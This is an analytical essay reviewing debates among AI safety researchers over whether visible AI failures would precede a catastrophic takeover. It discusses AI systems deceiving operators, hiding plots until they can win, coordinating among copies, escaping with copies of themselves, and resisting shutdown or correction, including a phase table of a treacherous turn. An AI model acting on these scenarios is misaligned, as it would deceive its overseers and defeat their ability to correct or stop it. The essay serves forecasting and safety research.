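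Even if copies of an AI system have identical aims, differences in their access are a problem for Hubinger's position. One copy may control a company's payments and be able to steal today, while another answers questions on a closed test network and may have no way of learning when the others plan to act. Shah said that humans are structurally very similar and still fail to coordinate, and that even identical systems can conflict if each wants something for itself. Hubinger accepted that some AI systems would have such preferences, but still expected them to cooperate much more easily than humans do.

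A shared deception is also harder to keep up across many copies. If a model reveals its deception in one conversation in a million, it will do so about a thousand times in a billion conversations. When every copy has the same aims, there is no honest copy that might report the others, but one confirmed case of deception is evidence against all of them.

A weaker version normally comes before a stronger one. Shah asked why anyone should assume that a system inclined to deceive would also be good at hiding it. Hubinger replied that developers would presumably catch a system that deceived clumsily in training and not deploy it. That would still be a precursor, but it would cause no public damage, and he thought damage mattered. He said that having studied reactor meltdowns in a laboratory is different from having Chernobyl as an example.

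Shah also doubted that separately trained systems would end up with the same wrong goals. Hubinger expected similar training to produce similar goals that were simpler stand-ins for what people wanted. He added that a deceptive system could shape the successor it was helping to build.

Shah listed five ways AI deception might be discovered, and the two researchers disagreed about which ones similarity would make less likely.

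| How the deception comes to light | Shah | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| A system too incompetent to have clear aims does something bad that shows what a stronger one would do | Not affected | Unsure, but would not call it a warning shot |
| A misaligned system bungles a deceptive plan | Not affected | Less likely, because the systems act together |
| A system about to be replaced tries a plan it expects to fail | Not affected | Less likely, because its successor has similar aims |
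| A human demonstrates it convincingly | Not affected | Not affected, and not a warning shot |
| Another AI demonstrates it convincingly | Less likely | Less likely |

Much of the disagreement in the table is about definitions. Shah counted discoveries made in training, and even a well-known OpenAI demonstration in which an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. Hubinger counted only cases in which a deployed model caused obvious harm in the real world. The disagreement in the row on replacement is substantive, and Hubinger's position is stronger if successors do inherit their predecessors' aims.

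### Free meals and the meaning of silence

In the 2018 conversation with Filan, when both were graduate students, Shah had given his general reason for expecting early failures. He argued that if takeoff is slow, a dangerous ability that nobody tested for will first appear in the weakest system that has it, and that system will do very minor damage. People can then switch it off, write a new test and fix the problem.

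Filan objected that the system might be trying to pass the tests. He was not sure that reading its thoughts would be enough either, because someone who could overhear Stalin's inner monologue might hear a lot about helping the workers of the world and very little about personal power. Shah expected that if trained systems did tend to acquire the wrong goals, researchers would find out within about five years. He thought work on the problem before then was worth only 10 to 20 per cent as much as work done afterwards.

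In the comments, Kokotajlo asked for a concrete example. He kept imagining systems that were either smart enough to hide their treachery until it was too late or too stupid for the problem to arise, again suggesting that the range between the two is narrow. Shah offered a story about an AI cashier at a restaurant, where customers discover that they get a free meal if they mention a painful break-up. The developer assumes the system will adapt once it detects the losses, but two days later it is still giving food away and the losses have reached millions of dollars. Months later, engineers find that the system could influence tips but not prices in training, and that it had learned to value tips a hundred times as much as other money. It gave meals away because customers who got one felt guilty and tipped well.

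The cashier hides nothing, so by the usual distinction this is an accident. It could still be a precursor of something much worse, because training has produced a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah expected safety researchers to make that connection quickly. Kokotajlo worried that companies would settle for an easy fix, or decide that the AI had not been smart enough and build a smarter one.

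He then described a case in which expecting warning shots is dangerous. A company has built a far more capable system, and MIRI says that it might already be deceptive and able to take over the world. The company replies that sudden jumps are unlikely and that there have been no warning shots, so it deploys the system. Shah thought this scenario quite likely and said he would probably argue much as the company did. He would start by taking the absence of earlier warnings as a reason to think MIRI wrong, then look at its actual arguments. His confidence depended on a slow takeoff. He recalled having put the chance of doom at something like 80 per cent for a fast takeoff, as far as he understood the idea.

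How reassuring a lack of alarming incidents is depends on how likely a dangerous system would be to cause them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of hidden danger is 30 per cent and that a safe system would have a 90 per cent chance of causing no alarming incidents. If a dangerous system would have only a 10 per cent chance of causing none, as Shah's view suggests, then seeing none lowers the chance of danger to about 5 per cent. If it would have an 80 per cent chance of causing none, as Kokotajlo feared, then seeing none lowers the chance of danger only to about 28 per cent.

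### Where Kokotajlo and Shah ended

Shah's main objection to Hubinger's argument was that it implicitly assumed a sudden jump, in which AI systems as a group go from barely managing any deception to coordinating a successful treacherous turn. Kokotajlo disagreed. He distinguished the ability to take over the world from the ability to deceive and the ability to judge one's own chances, and argued that all three can improve smoothly. If skill at deception and self-assessment arrive first, no system makes an attempt until it is likely to win, and the first attempt succeeds. He compared this to a ship's captain who suspects his crew of planning a mutiny. The captain will probably not see a failed mutiny first, because the sailors keep quiet until there are enough of them.

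Shah asked why such systems would not deceive people about smaller things. He gave the example of an AI that tricks a chief executive into handing over all of a company's money, and noted that humans constantly deceive one another without first being able to conquer the world. Kokotajlo thought the executive would try to get the money back or have the AI shut down, so the trick would often not be worth it. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system that needs only a few hours to get what it wants, or one that spends the money on a copy of itself in North Korea. He accepted that small deceptions were the default if takeoff is slow and involves many different systems, but he put most of his probability on other scenarios.

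Shah eventually agreed that there may be no failed attempt to take over the world before a successful one. He did not think this mattered much for predicting the future, since he had been expecting lesser deceptions all along. It mattered to Kokotajlo because he had met people who were reassured by the idea that AI systems would try to take over and fail first. Kokotajlo also expected lesser warnings to make institutions only moderately more careful, whereas Shah thought they would make a major difference.

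When Kokotajlo asked for numbers, Shah gave these:

| Kind of event | Shah's examples | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Some real damage, mostly to reputation and trust | An assistant pretends it can't use a scheduling tool; a cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under the rug | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI embezzles from the company it runs, or operates a Ponzi scheme | 90% |
| Major damage and huge news | An AI blows up a building and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
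| A failed attempt to take over the world | None given | 20% |

Shah's estimates are conditional. He assumed no sudden jump in ability, and that developers would not have solved the problem by the time AI systems able to do the damage in a given row were doing a significant amount of the world's work. That point comes later for the graver events, so the rows describe different moments. He left out of the last row attempts that only other AI systems defeat, since humans would already have lost control. He said the 20 per cent reflected little more than his unwillingness to give an extreme number.

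Kokotajlo and Shah did not settle whether a lack of real-world damage would require a discontinuity. Kokotajlo said he might accept that a lack of damage would *probably* mean there had been a discontinuity, and objected only to treating this as certain. He asked Shah to grant that Hubinger's forecast, in which deployed deceptive systems cause no obvious harm beforehand, was at least plausible without a discontinuity, but Shah refused.

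Kokotajlo is right that a smooth rise in ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour once a system judges that it can win. But Hubinger's forecast requires more than deceptive systems waiting to attempt a takeover. Every such system must also forgo the smaller thefts and lies that would benefit it sooner, or get away with all of them. There may well be no failed takeover attempt before a successful one, but it would be unusual for deceptive systems never to commit smaller offences first.

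## Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff speeds, 2021–2022

Shah did not accept that deceptive AI systems might do no visible damage until the end, unless their abilities jumped suddenly. Christiano had argued in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that such a jump is unlikely. Yudkowsky replied to the essay section by section on 14 September 2021, and the two then debated it in a chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). MIRI published the log with deliberately little editing, along with others from the same autumn.

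Yudkowsky and Christiano talk mostly about economic growth and the history of technology. They mention disasters only in passing, so readers have to fill in some of the reasoning to see what either view implies about them.

### From growth to disasters

Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff comes from this essay. World output must double over four years before it first doubles in one year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, or grows a little under 3 per cent a year. Christiano described a fast takeoff as one in which growth goes from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent without a period at around 30 per cent in between. He thought it more likely that AI would push growth to something like 50 per cent a year, and that AI able to double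 the economy annually would follow some years later. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Christiano's case rests on two premises. The first is that a worse version of an invention is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. The second is that a slightly worse version of an enormously powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. Few people dispute the first premise, and Yudkowsky mostly attacks the second in his reply.

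Christiano concluded that the most powerful AI will arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and people are probably alarmed. He did not say that this would include deaths. The phrase could equally describe factories that build factories, or half of all office workers losing their jobs within two years.

A forecast of visible disasters requires more than gradual takeoff. The weaker systems must be in wide use for years, in jobs where their failures hurt people. They must also share whatever flaw would make later systems catastrophic, and that flaw must do harm while they are still weak. Gradual takeoff makes wide use likely, but it doesn't imply that the weaker systems share the flaw or that it does harm early. The forecast therefore also has to assume that harm grows along with usefulness. This assumption could be false, since the economy could double in four years on the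 work of AI systems that behave impeccably, either because they are well aligned or because they are misaligned and waiting to act.

### Nuclear piles, chimpanzees and Bitcoin

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's picture of a fast takeoff did not match his own. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until everyone died within seconds, with no period of 3,000 per cent growth beforehand. He thought that world output tends to stay on trend because it is the sum of so many things, but that an AI that builds its own microscopic machinery can leave the trend without the economy pulling it back.

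Yudkowsky accepted that there would technically be precursors. The first nuclear reactor went critical in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. An hour earlier there had been a pile that was almost critical, but it gave no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed. He said people will always be able to look back and find earlier systems that pointed the way to the final one.

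Yudkowsky did not accept that an earlier system with 95 per cent of the technology would have at least 10 per cent of the effect. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery and have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He knew of no earlier company with 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

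Yudkowsky's best example is a nuclear reactor, because the mathematics is simple. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. One neutron then leads to an average of k^n neutrons after *n* generations. After 10,000 generations, the average is about 0.00005 if *k* is 0.999 and about 22,000 if *k* is 1.001. Yudkowsky expected AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold. Christiano had written that AI mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the gap might be only a month or an hour.

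Below the threshold, one neutron produces a total of 1 / (1 − *k*) neutrons before the chain dies out, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago counted neutrons as they added layers to the pile and could predict roughly when it would go critical, while people in the street outside noticed nothing. The reactor example therefore supports Yudkowsky's view of public effects, but it also shows that anyone who measures the right quantity can see a sharp threshold coming well in advance.

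Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so a small change could make their descendants far better at both. AI developers, he argued, will be trying to make their systems useful all along, and a quantity that people work hard to raise usually rises steadily. Astral Codex Ten compares chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department and then opens one. Sales leap overnight, but only because the chief executive had overlooked something obvious. Yudkowsky thought the human case still showed that a modest design change can produce very wide ability, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI researchers might find such a change before shallower systems have had time to spread through the economy.

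Christiano's argument is more persuasive about usefulness than about harm. He remarked that features of a technology often change rapidly when nobody is optimising them. Developers optimise usefulness and try to suppress the harm they can see. By his own reasoning, harm need not rise smoothly even if usefulness does.

Yudkowsky's examples also differ in whether small accidents came before large-scale harm. The Wright Flyer crossed a threshold from not flying to flying, but early aeroplane accidents were small. The first person to die in a powered aeroplane crash was Thomas Selfridge, a passenger of Orville Wright's, in 1908, and it was decades before one crash could kill hundreds. Nuclear weapons caused mass deaths before the first fatal criticality accident. Harry Daghlian, the first person to die from such an accident, received his fatal dose at Los Alamos on 21 August 1945, two weeks after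 the bombing of Hiroshima. Both technologies began working suddenly, but they differed in how much damage the first working version could do and in whether anyone intended that damage.

### Hiding and striking

Of Yudkowsky's arguments, the one about concealment bears most directly on whether smaller disasters would come first. He wrote that an AI that can hide only 95 per cent of the meaning of its acts from its programmers will exist before one that can act while hiding everything, though perhaps only two hours before. The weaker AI will do nothing, to avoid being caught by its operators. The ability to hide grows smoothly, but behaviour changes suddenly when the system becomes confident that it can hide everything. The earlier model of acting or waiting follows the same logic, except that the AI there waits to avoid defeat rather than detection.

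An even weaker AI would understand only part of the situation and avoid some actions its operators would dislike. Yudkowsky expected the operators to be pleased with it.

His 95 per cent is a figure of speech, but taking it literally shows how reliably a system would have to hide its actions. If operators notice one hidden act in twenty, they are more likely than not to have caught the system by its fourteenth act. To have an even chance of completing a takeover that needs a thousand hidden acts without being noticed, the system must hide each one with a probability of about 99.93 per cent. For a single theft, 95 per cent may be good enough. A long plan therefore requires near-perfect concealment, but the smaller deceptions that Shah expected do not.

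Astral Codex Ten illustrates the argument with another example, a hypothetical AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. The AI believes it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity, so it waits a year and pretends to be less intelligent than it is. To outside observers, AI progress looks disappointing in the year before the catastrophe.

Yudkowsky's other example was the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wrote that nobody has to fly a small plane into a building and kill a hundred people before somebody else flies several large planes into buildings and kills three thousand, and that a news story a tenth the size does not necessarily appear a year earlier. He added that he would not be at all surprised if there had been some earlier event of that kind, but that the world's response to the two was plainly discontinuous.

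Al-Qaeda had carried out a smaller attack in August 1998, when its truck bombs killed 224 people at the American embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, about a thirteenth of the toll of the September 11 attacks. The method was different, but the organisation and its aims were the same. The United States responded with cruise missiles and left its airport security much as it was. The example therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim about responses much better than his claim about earlier events. It is also a weak guide to how an AI would behave, because a terrorist group gains recruits and attention from a small attack, while an AI planning a takeover would gain nothing from attention.

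### "So what"

Yudkowsky accepted that AI could have large effects on the world before a catastrophe. In one scenario he described, a group uses an advanced language model on Twitter to persuade voters in rich countries to open their borders and allow more house-building. World output doubles over four years, which passes Christiano's test, and then somebody builds the AI that ends the world. Yudkowsky commented, "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." He said the same of a scenario in which a superhuman translation system makes its owners a lot of money for six months.

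Yudkowsky thought it likely that little would happen before a catastrophe, but he was nearly certain that whatever did happen would not save anyone. A visible disaster in, say, 2024 would have counted against the first claim in his reply but not the second.

Yudkowsky expected AI to have little economic effect before a catastrophe, partly because of bureaucracy. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the remaining time was spent getting permission to sell it. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when the world ended. If he is right, slow approval would also prevent many accidents, such as crashes involving driverless cars that regulators never license. It would do less to restrain software that anyone can download, and Christiano doubted that every jurisdiction would refuse to build things.

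Yudkowsky could imagine some large harms in the less regulated areas. In one scenario, which he said was not his main prediction, people outside OpenAI clone a version of GPT-5 that persuades hundreds of millions of susceptible people to give away much of their income, and many governments cannot stop it. Most people would consider that a visible disaster, at least financially. He also said that in ten years AI companions might be a hundred-billion-dollar industry and the cause of a growing moral panic. He said he was more confident about AI that had already "risen out of the atmosphere". Before that point he expected turbulence, because minds as capable as humans can do some strange things.

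The two men also had different ideas of what a world alarmed about AI would look like. Christiano clarified that by "things get crazy" he meant something like Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Yudkowsky's version, which an observer could easily miss, was a lot of people looking around nervously and privately wondering whether he had been right, while nobody could say so in public.

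### Christiano's replies

In his live replies, Christiano said he expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and a large speed-up in programming well before the end. Yudkowsky thought that Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, was surprisingly capable when it appeared. Christiano replied that it was a radically better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. Coding assistants have since become steadily more useful, as Christiano predicted. This is only modest evidence against Yudkowsky, who had said he would not be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a huge leap within two years.

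Yudkowsky and Christiano then argued about AI that does AI research. Christiano thought such AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. If human research doubles the quality of AI systems in about a year, AI will take over the work when it can also double their quality in about a year. He saw no reason why AI would overtake humans only once it could double its ability in ten seconds. Similarly, he said, one would expect human culture to overtake biological evolution when the two were equally fast.

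Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress, and whether journal editors had to work twice as fast for research as a whole to count as twice as fast. Christiano said he meant overall output, with whatever bottlenecks exist in practice. He conceded that a very sudden takeoff becomes very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or for some reason can't, and then one day start.

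Even without that, his gradual takeoff is quick at the end. He said that after AI first doubles the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If the pattern continued exactly, all the later doublings would happen within twelve months of the first. So most of the time in which smaller disasters could happen and people could learn from them would come earlier, while AI is useful but not yet driving its own development.

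Christiano's last argument was that large, cheap jumps happen where few people are trying. He, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed Go in detail when they met again on 20 and 21 September. Go programs had gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or sixteen years' progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and generous measurement, Christiano's best guess was that it arrived ten years ahead of the trend. He accepted that this was a big jump, but attributed it to how little anyone had spent on Go before. He expected that by the time AI was close to transforming the world, the industry would have invested trillions and already taken the easy gains.

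Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the outer limit of how abrupt a technological jump could plausibly be. Even so, he said, the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and a few more years and tens of billions would have made the bomb a significant but not absurd improvement in destruction per dollar. He also said the Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered.

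Christiano also argued that if some prototype could rise to overwhelming power in a day, there must have been a system years earlier that could do it in a month, and that system would have done it first. This is a good argument against a catastrophe that takes one day, but a much weaker one for smaller disasters beforehand, because the slower system would still succeed rather than fail and serve as a warning. People might have a month to notice it.

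### Where the dangerous system comes from

Yudkowsky framed his objection using the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", useful facts that can be discovered but aren't yet widely known. He argued that Christiano's forecast requires that by then nobody has an important secret about how to build powerful AI. Otherwise a company could spend a billion dollars on the right path before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Yudkowsky thought that real inventions often come from a neglected corner of a large field. He could also imagine the dangerous system coming from the part of the field that was attracting the most investment, and thought everybody would still die in that case.

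Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues returned to this in October and November, when a new system, EfficientZero, learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. By one estimate, the best previous version of DeepMind's MuZero would have needed about four times as much experience. Yudkowsky at first thought the result might falsify Christiano's view. Christiano guessed that earlier improvements had been about fourfold one year and twofold the next, so he found another fourfold improvement hardly shocking. He also did not think many people had been working on the problem.

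Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether his view had a "load-bearing assumption" that world-changing AI would come from the mainstream rather than a strange corner of the field. Christiano said it definitely relied on something like that. He expected anything close to transformative AI to have far more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021. A major application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

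This assumption matters more than the growth figures to whether smaller disasters come first. Earlier versions of a mainstream system have millions of users, and when those versions lie to customers or wreck a company's accounts, somebody usually complains in public. A prototype in one laboratory has no such record and could go from its first success to a decisive failure with only a few dozen people watching. But wide use exposes only the mistakes that older versions make, and a newer version may have a flaw that the older ones were too weak to show.

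### Statements about danger in the logs

On 21 September, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether he worried more about AI than about bioengineering. Christiano said he did, because wiping out life with biology takes "deliberate and reasonably competent malice" and can fail in many ways, whereas misaligned AI creates competitors with different goals unless people work to prevent it. He called this danger "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", although a fast takeoff makes advance preparation more valuable. Yudkowsky attributed much of the threat to speed and strength, because he expected AI to become too strong for anyone to adjust.

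Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano estimated how much death or damage AI would cause before a final catastrophe, in this exchange or in the one a week earlier. Christiano came closest to addressing this when he complained that he couldn't tell what Yudkowsky's view ruled out, because it predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand". They looked for something to bet on and eventually settled on AI performance at the mathematics olympiad, which is unrelated to whether smaller disasters would come first.

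Christiano's remark about takeoff speed makes it harder to use his 2018 essay to predict warning shots. If misalignment does not depend on takeoff speed, a gradual takeoff only keeps weaker AI systems around for longer, without making any system safer or more dangerous in itself.

### Smooth capability and uneven harm

How much this extra time is worth can be put into a rough calculation, with invented numbers. Suppose that AI systems cause serious accidents at random at an average rate of *r* a year, and that each accident does as much harm as the systems of the day are capable of. Suppose also that this maximum grows tenfold at each step. From a thousand deaths to nearly everyone alive is about seven steps. If the seven steps take *T* years, the chance of at least one accident along the way is

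1 − e^(−rT).

| Time per step | One accident a year | Ten accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| One month | 44% | 99.7% |
| One week | 13% | 74% |

Capability grows equally smoothly in every row, but the chance of a visible disaster depends on how often accidents happen and how long the dangerous period lasts, which a smooth curve doesn't show. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes the general point with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but still too steep to ski safely. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from doing 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and becomes far superhuman within another year. At an average of one accident a year, three years gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one, so even a frightening takeoff can leave time for accidental disasters.

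The calculation leaves out systems that choose when to act, so it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument about concealment. But that argument applies only to hostile systems that understand their situation. It gives no reason to expect that millions of cruder systems will operate for years without killing anyone by mistake.

Christiano restated his position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), a reply to a long list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky had published that month. He still expected AI systems to get better at improving AI gradually, much as human researchers do, and he thought it very unlikely that a single failure would rapidly lead to doom. He wrote that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would have either killed people in more boring ways or greatly advanced human research.

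In the same essay he agreed with Yudkowsky on many points. He wrote that there may be no fire alarm, and no strong consensus about the danger until AI systems already pose a meaningful existential risk each year. Once AI has a large impact, he thought, it will more likely take years than decades to change the world beyond recognition, and might take months. He also observed that people usually solve technical problems by trial and error, but companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not be forced to solve it until it is too late.

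This concession is compatible with his expectation of gradual change, but makes it much less reassuring. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that handles refunds, and the agent has learned to lie to customers when lying closes the case faster. Customers complain about the lies they discover, and the company trains the agent until the complaints stop. The company now has a better product, but it hasn't had to find out whether the agent became honest or learned which lies go unnoticed, and no customer will pay extra for it to find out.

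Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought they could still learn from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can study the refund agent even if its maker has no commercial reason to. But he did not expect AI developers to face the same pressure as aircraft manufacturers, whose planes crash if engineers misunderstand them.

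## Shah, Tallinn and Ngo with Yudkowsky: warnings seen but not fixed

Christiano thought researchers could learn to align powerful AI by studying the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky doubted this more than he doubted that the failures would happen. When other researchers pressed him for details in the autumn of 2021, he described several scenarios in which developers catch an AI misbehaving and everyone dies anyway.

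### The fuss over "Something Zero"

On 6 November 2021, Shah asked for a concrete account of how somebody would build a superintelligence and how it would end up with the wrong aims. Shah and Yudkowsky imagined a much larger version of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. In their scenario, its developers naively train it on all the video games, text and image prediction, computer puzzles, and simple physical tasks with robots and webcams.

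In Yudkowsky's story, people are arguing about whether to let this system trade stocks, while its researchers keep getting more out of less computing power. Then it starts talking to people and visibly trying to manipulate them. It has learned that some of its tasks depend on humans, so its plans now take humans into account. Yudkowsky compared this to Super Mario Bros., where a player has to understand the small walking enemies called Goombas to get past them. He thought the system might equally learn to do this by writing code alongside programmers.

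Shah wasn't sure this would happen as quickly as Yudkowsky seemed to believe, but he expected it eventually. He could see how it led to catastrophe if the early manipulation did not worry the programmers. He called that "potentially cruxy" for the probability of doom, meaning the probability might depend on it, though he did not think it was the main issue.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, even if Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, understood he was "looking straight at death", the company would be unable to remove the cause of the manipulation, and advanced AI would keep getting easier for others to build. Shah guessed that the problem was social dynamics, plus the ease of making things look fixed. Yudkowsky answered that the problem was the lack of any actual fix. In his view, the easy ways of stopping the warning signs would only hide them, and a developer who knew this could only wait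 for somebody else to destroy the world.

He said that in this version people die with an unrealistic amount of dignity, his word for handling a losing situation well, and that in the realistic version they die much faster. An unsigned compilation, *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, collects similar passages. In one, from the debate with Christiano, the operators of an early AI recognise the danger, back off and try to align it. They fail, and then either they go ahead anyway or somebody else does.

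Some invented numbers illustrate the part about other developers. Suppose five laboratories could build such a system, and each has a 95 per cent chance of stopping after the warning. The chance that all five stop is 77 per cent. If the technology gets easier and twenty laboratories could build it, the chance that all of them stop falls to 36 per cent. This assumes that the laboratories decide independently, but a law or a bad enough scare might stop them all at once.

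### Why a visible fault might have no repair

Developers can label the manipulation as bad and train a weak system until it stops, because they understand its outputs and survive its mistakes. Yudkowsky pointed out that this wouldn't work for a superintelligence asked to make a billion molecular machines, because the first machine to wipe out humanity would leave nobody to label it as bad. Developers therefore have to train on safe tasks and hope that what the system learns carries over to dangerous ones.

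Yudkowsky expected the competence to carry over but not the lesson. His precedent was human evolution, which selected people only for passing on their genes but produced a species that builds Moon rockets and has little interest in maximising its descendants. In a February 2022 follow-up, he argued that even perfect learning would not help, because a system that learned exactly what makes human raters give high marks would learn that fooling them works. Something Zero would be manipulating the same people who were correcting the fault.

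Shah agreed that nothing guaranteed the lesson would carry over, but he saw no strong reason it must fail to. He argued that nobody would conclude that a robot trained to drive blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. He also said an advanced system would already have learned human concepts from text, and training might well connect it to the right ones. Yudkowsky thought world-saving tasks differed from safe ones far more than one car differs from another.

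He also relied on MIRI's own failures. An AI is "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down, even though they built it imperfectly. MIRI's researchers had looked for a goal that would make an AI accept a shutdown without trying to bring one about. Soares said they had hoped to show that corrigibility conflicted only superficially with pursuing a goal effectively, but had failed. Some of their designs gave the AI a reason to talk people into shutting it down. Others left it willing to bet at unreasonable odds that nobody would shut it down.

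Those results concern idealised agents, and a small group's failure to find a solution is weak evidence that none exists. It is stronger evidence that a laboratory would not find one in the few months after a warning.

Soares added that a weak, young AI might accept a correction because it is corrigible, because it is already pursuing what is good, or because it wants something else entirely and calculates that accepting is better than risking a shutdown. Its operators would see the same obedience in all three cases.

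Shah hoped that better tools would help tell these cases apart. He suggested AI assistants that label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, and others that search for inputs on which a system would misbehave. Yudkowsky had his own list of such ideas and guessed that about three in sixty might work. But he thought they would mainly produce stronger evidence that the systems were planning to kill people, without giving anyone a way to change those plans. Shah replied that developers could train on the bad inputs, which does change the system. This returned them to the question of whether the effects of such training would last in a stronger system.

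A week later they discussed debate, a training method in which two copies of an AI defend rival answers and a human picks the winner. Yudkowsky asked what the humans should do if each AI tells them that the other's plan is murderous. Such warnings could hardly be plainer, but on their own they would only give the humans a reason to reject both plans. Shah answered that if the training generalised as intended, the case for a plan would break down into steps that people could follow.

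Yudkowsky did not expect that debate to get that far. He expected models trained on text to remain poor at serious engineering while a descendant of MuZero ended the world. That expectation has held up poorly, since developers have built strong programming and mathematics systems on top of text-trained models, though he had allowed that fairly small design changes might make a difference. If the dangerous systems descend from those already in wide use, early failures should be more informative than he assumed.

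### What early failures would teach

On 7 November, Yudkowsky complained that his colleagues treated AI like a rocket that would fly unless something unusual went wrong. He thought rockets explode by default, and that the first four launches blow up even when the engineers have tried hard. He said optimists normally find this out and become wiser, but with AI the failure that would teach them kills everybody. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would grow more pessimistic as they watched their ideas fail. He withdrew the offer when he realised that the failure Yudkowsky had in mind was extinction.

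Shah then distinguished two meanings of the claim that people must succeed on the first try. He accepted that the first time anyone builds a superintelligence they can't control, a mistake in aligning it is fatal. He mostly rejected the claim that people can learn almost nothing about that situation from work on weaker, controllable systems. If Yudkowsky and Soares believed this, he said, it would explain much of their confidence in doom. He could see how it might be true. Weak systems might respond well to training only because they lack general intelligence, or because they are misaligned and waiting for a chance to act. Takeoff might also be too fast for anyone to study the safe systems closest to superintelligence.

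Yudkowsky said that early failures teach something. The researchers who gathered at Dartmouth in the 1950s hoped to make great progress on machine intelligence in a single summer. Their failure taught them that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to build an intelligent machine in 1957. Dartmouth is a good example of how little one failure can teach, but the field then had decades of further attempts to learn from. The comparison therefore supports Yudkowsky only if very little time separates the first clear warning from the decisive system.

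Shah had explained his relative optimism in an email the day before. He wrote that many methods don't solve the problem but do raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. For example, developers could build a system that only proposes plans, which people then carry out. To cause extinction, such a plan would have to be so complicated that the people following it didn't notice where it led. A partial fix like this might last until AI could end the danger. Yudkowsky replied that plans powerful enough to save the world would already be too complicated for people to check.

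Shah also thought an AI's aims might turn out good enough without much effort, and he expected some agreement among developers to avoid the riskiest projects. He accepted that he would be very pessimistic if he believed that superintelligence was coming soon, that it would have the wrong aims by default, and that nobody had a realistic prospect of a technical fix.

At the end of February 2022, MIRI opened a thread on the whole series of conversations, where Matthew Gray questioned how Shah arrived at his probabilities. Shah explained that he lists the features of the world a proposed solution needs, estimates how likely each is, and multiplies the probabilities as if they were independent. Gray applied this to whole numbers: half are even and half are odd, so the method gives a 25 per cent chance that a number is both, though no number is. Shah answered that the method can also give too low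 a probability. Half of all whole numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four, so it gives a 12.5 per cent chance that a number is both, but the correct figure is 25 per cent.

The even-and-odd case is roughly how Yudkowsky sees an AI that is both very powerful and willing to accept correction. Shah doubts that the two properties conflict that strongly, and if he is right, multiplying does not make his estimates too optimistic.

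### The phases of a treacherous turn

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, had sent Yudkowsky written comments that September. Tallinn asked what it would mean, concretely, for a training experiment to enter a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky answered by describing a sequence of phases.

| Phase | What the AI does | What its operators would see |
|---|---|---|
| Overt plotting | Works out that taking over would serve its aims, but not that it should conceal this | Plots in plain view |
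| Hiding and biding | Understands how operators react to its actions, and waits for more power | The plots stop |
| Escape | Gets a copy or a redesigned version of itself out of their reach | Perhaps a stray copy on the internet, more likely nothing |
| Doomed | Already has a better than 90 per cent chance of winning, and waits to improve it | Nothing |
| Terminal | Acts, once more waiting would cost more than it gains | Everyone dies within seconds |

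Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of sudden catastrophe, thought it more likely than not that a system would plot openly before it learned to hide its plans, perhaps long before. But he expected this precursor to happen inside a laboratory, where it might not harm anyone or become public.

Yudkowsky did not expect the operators to respond well. By default, he wrote, they smile at one another and find a reason to continue, perhaps after training away the visible signs. Later the system realises that people are watching and drops the plots. The operators tell themselves, "Oh, yay, it stopped plotting", and credit their latest training method. Even less careful operators would try no remedy and would assume that the AI had become smart enough to be nice. The quotation comes from Yudkowsky's 25 September reply to Tallinn, which *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* reproduces.

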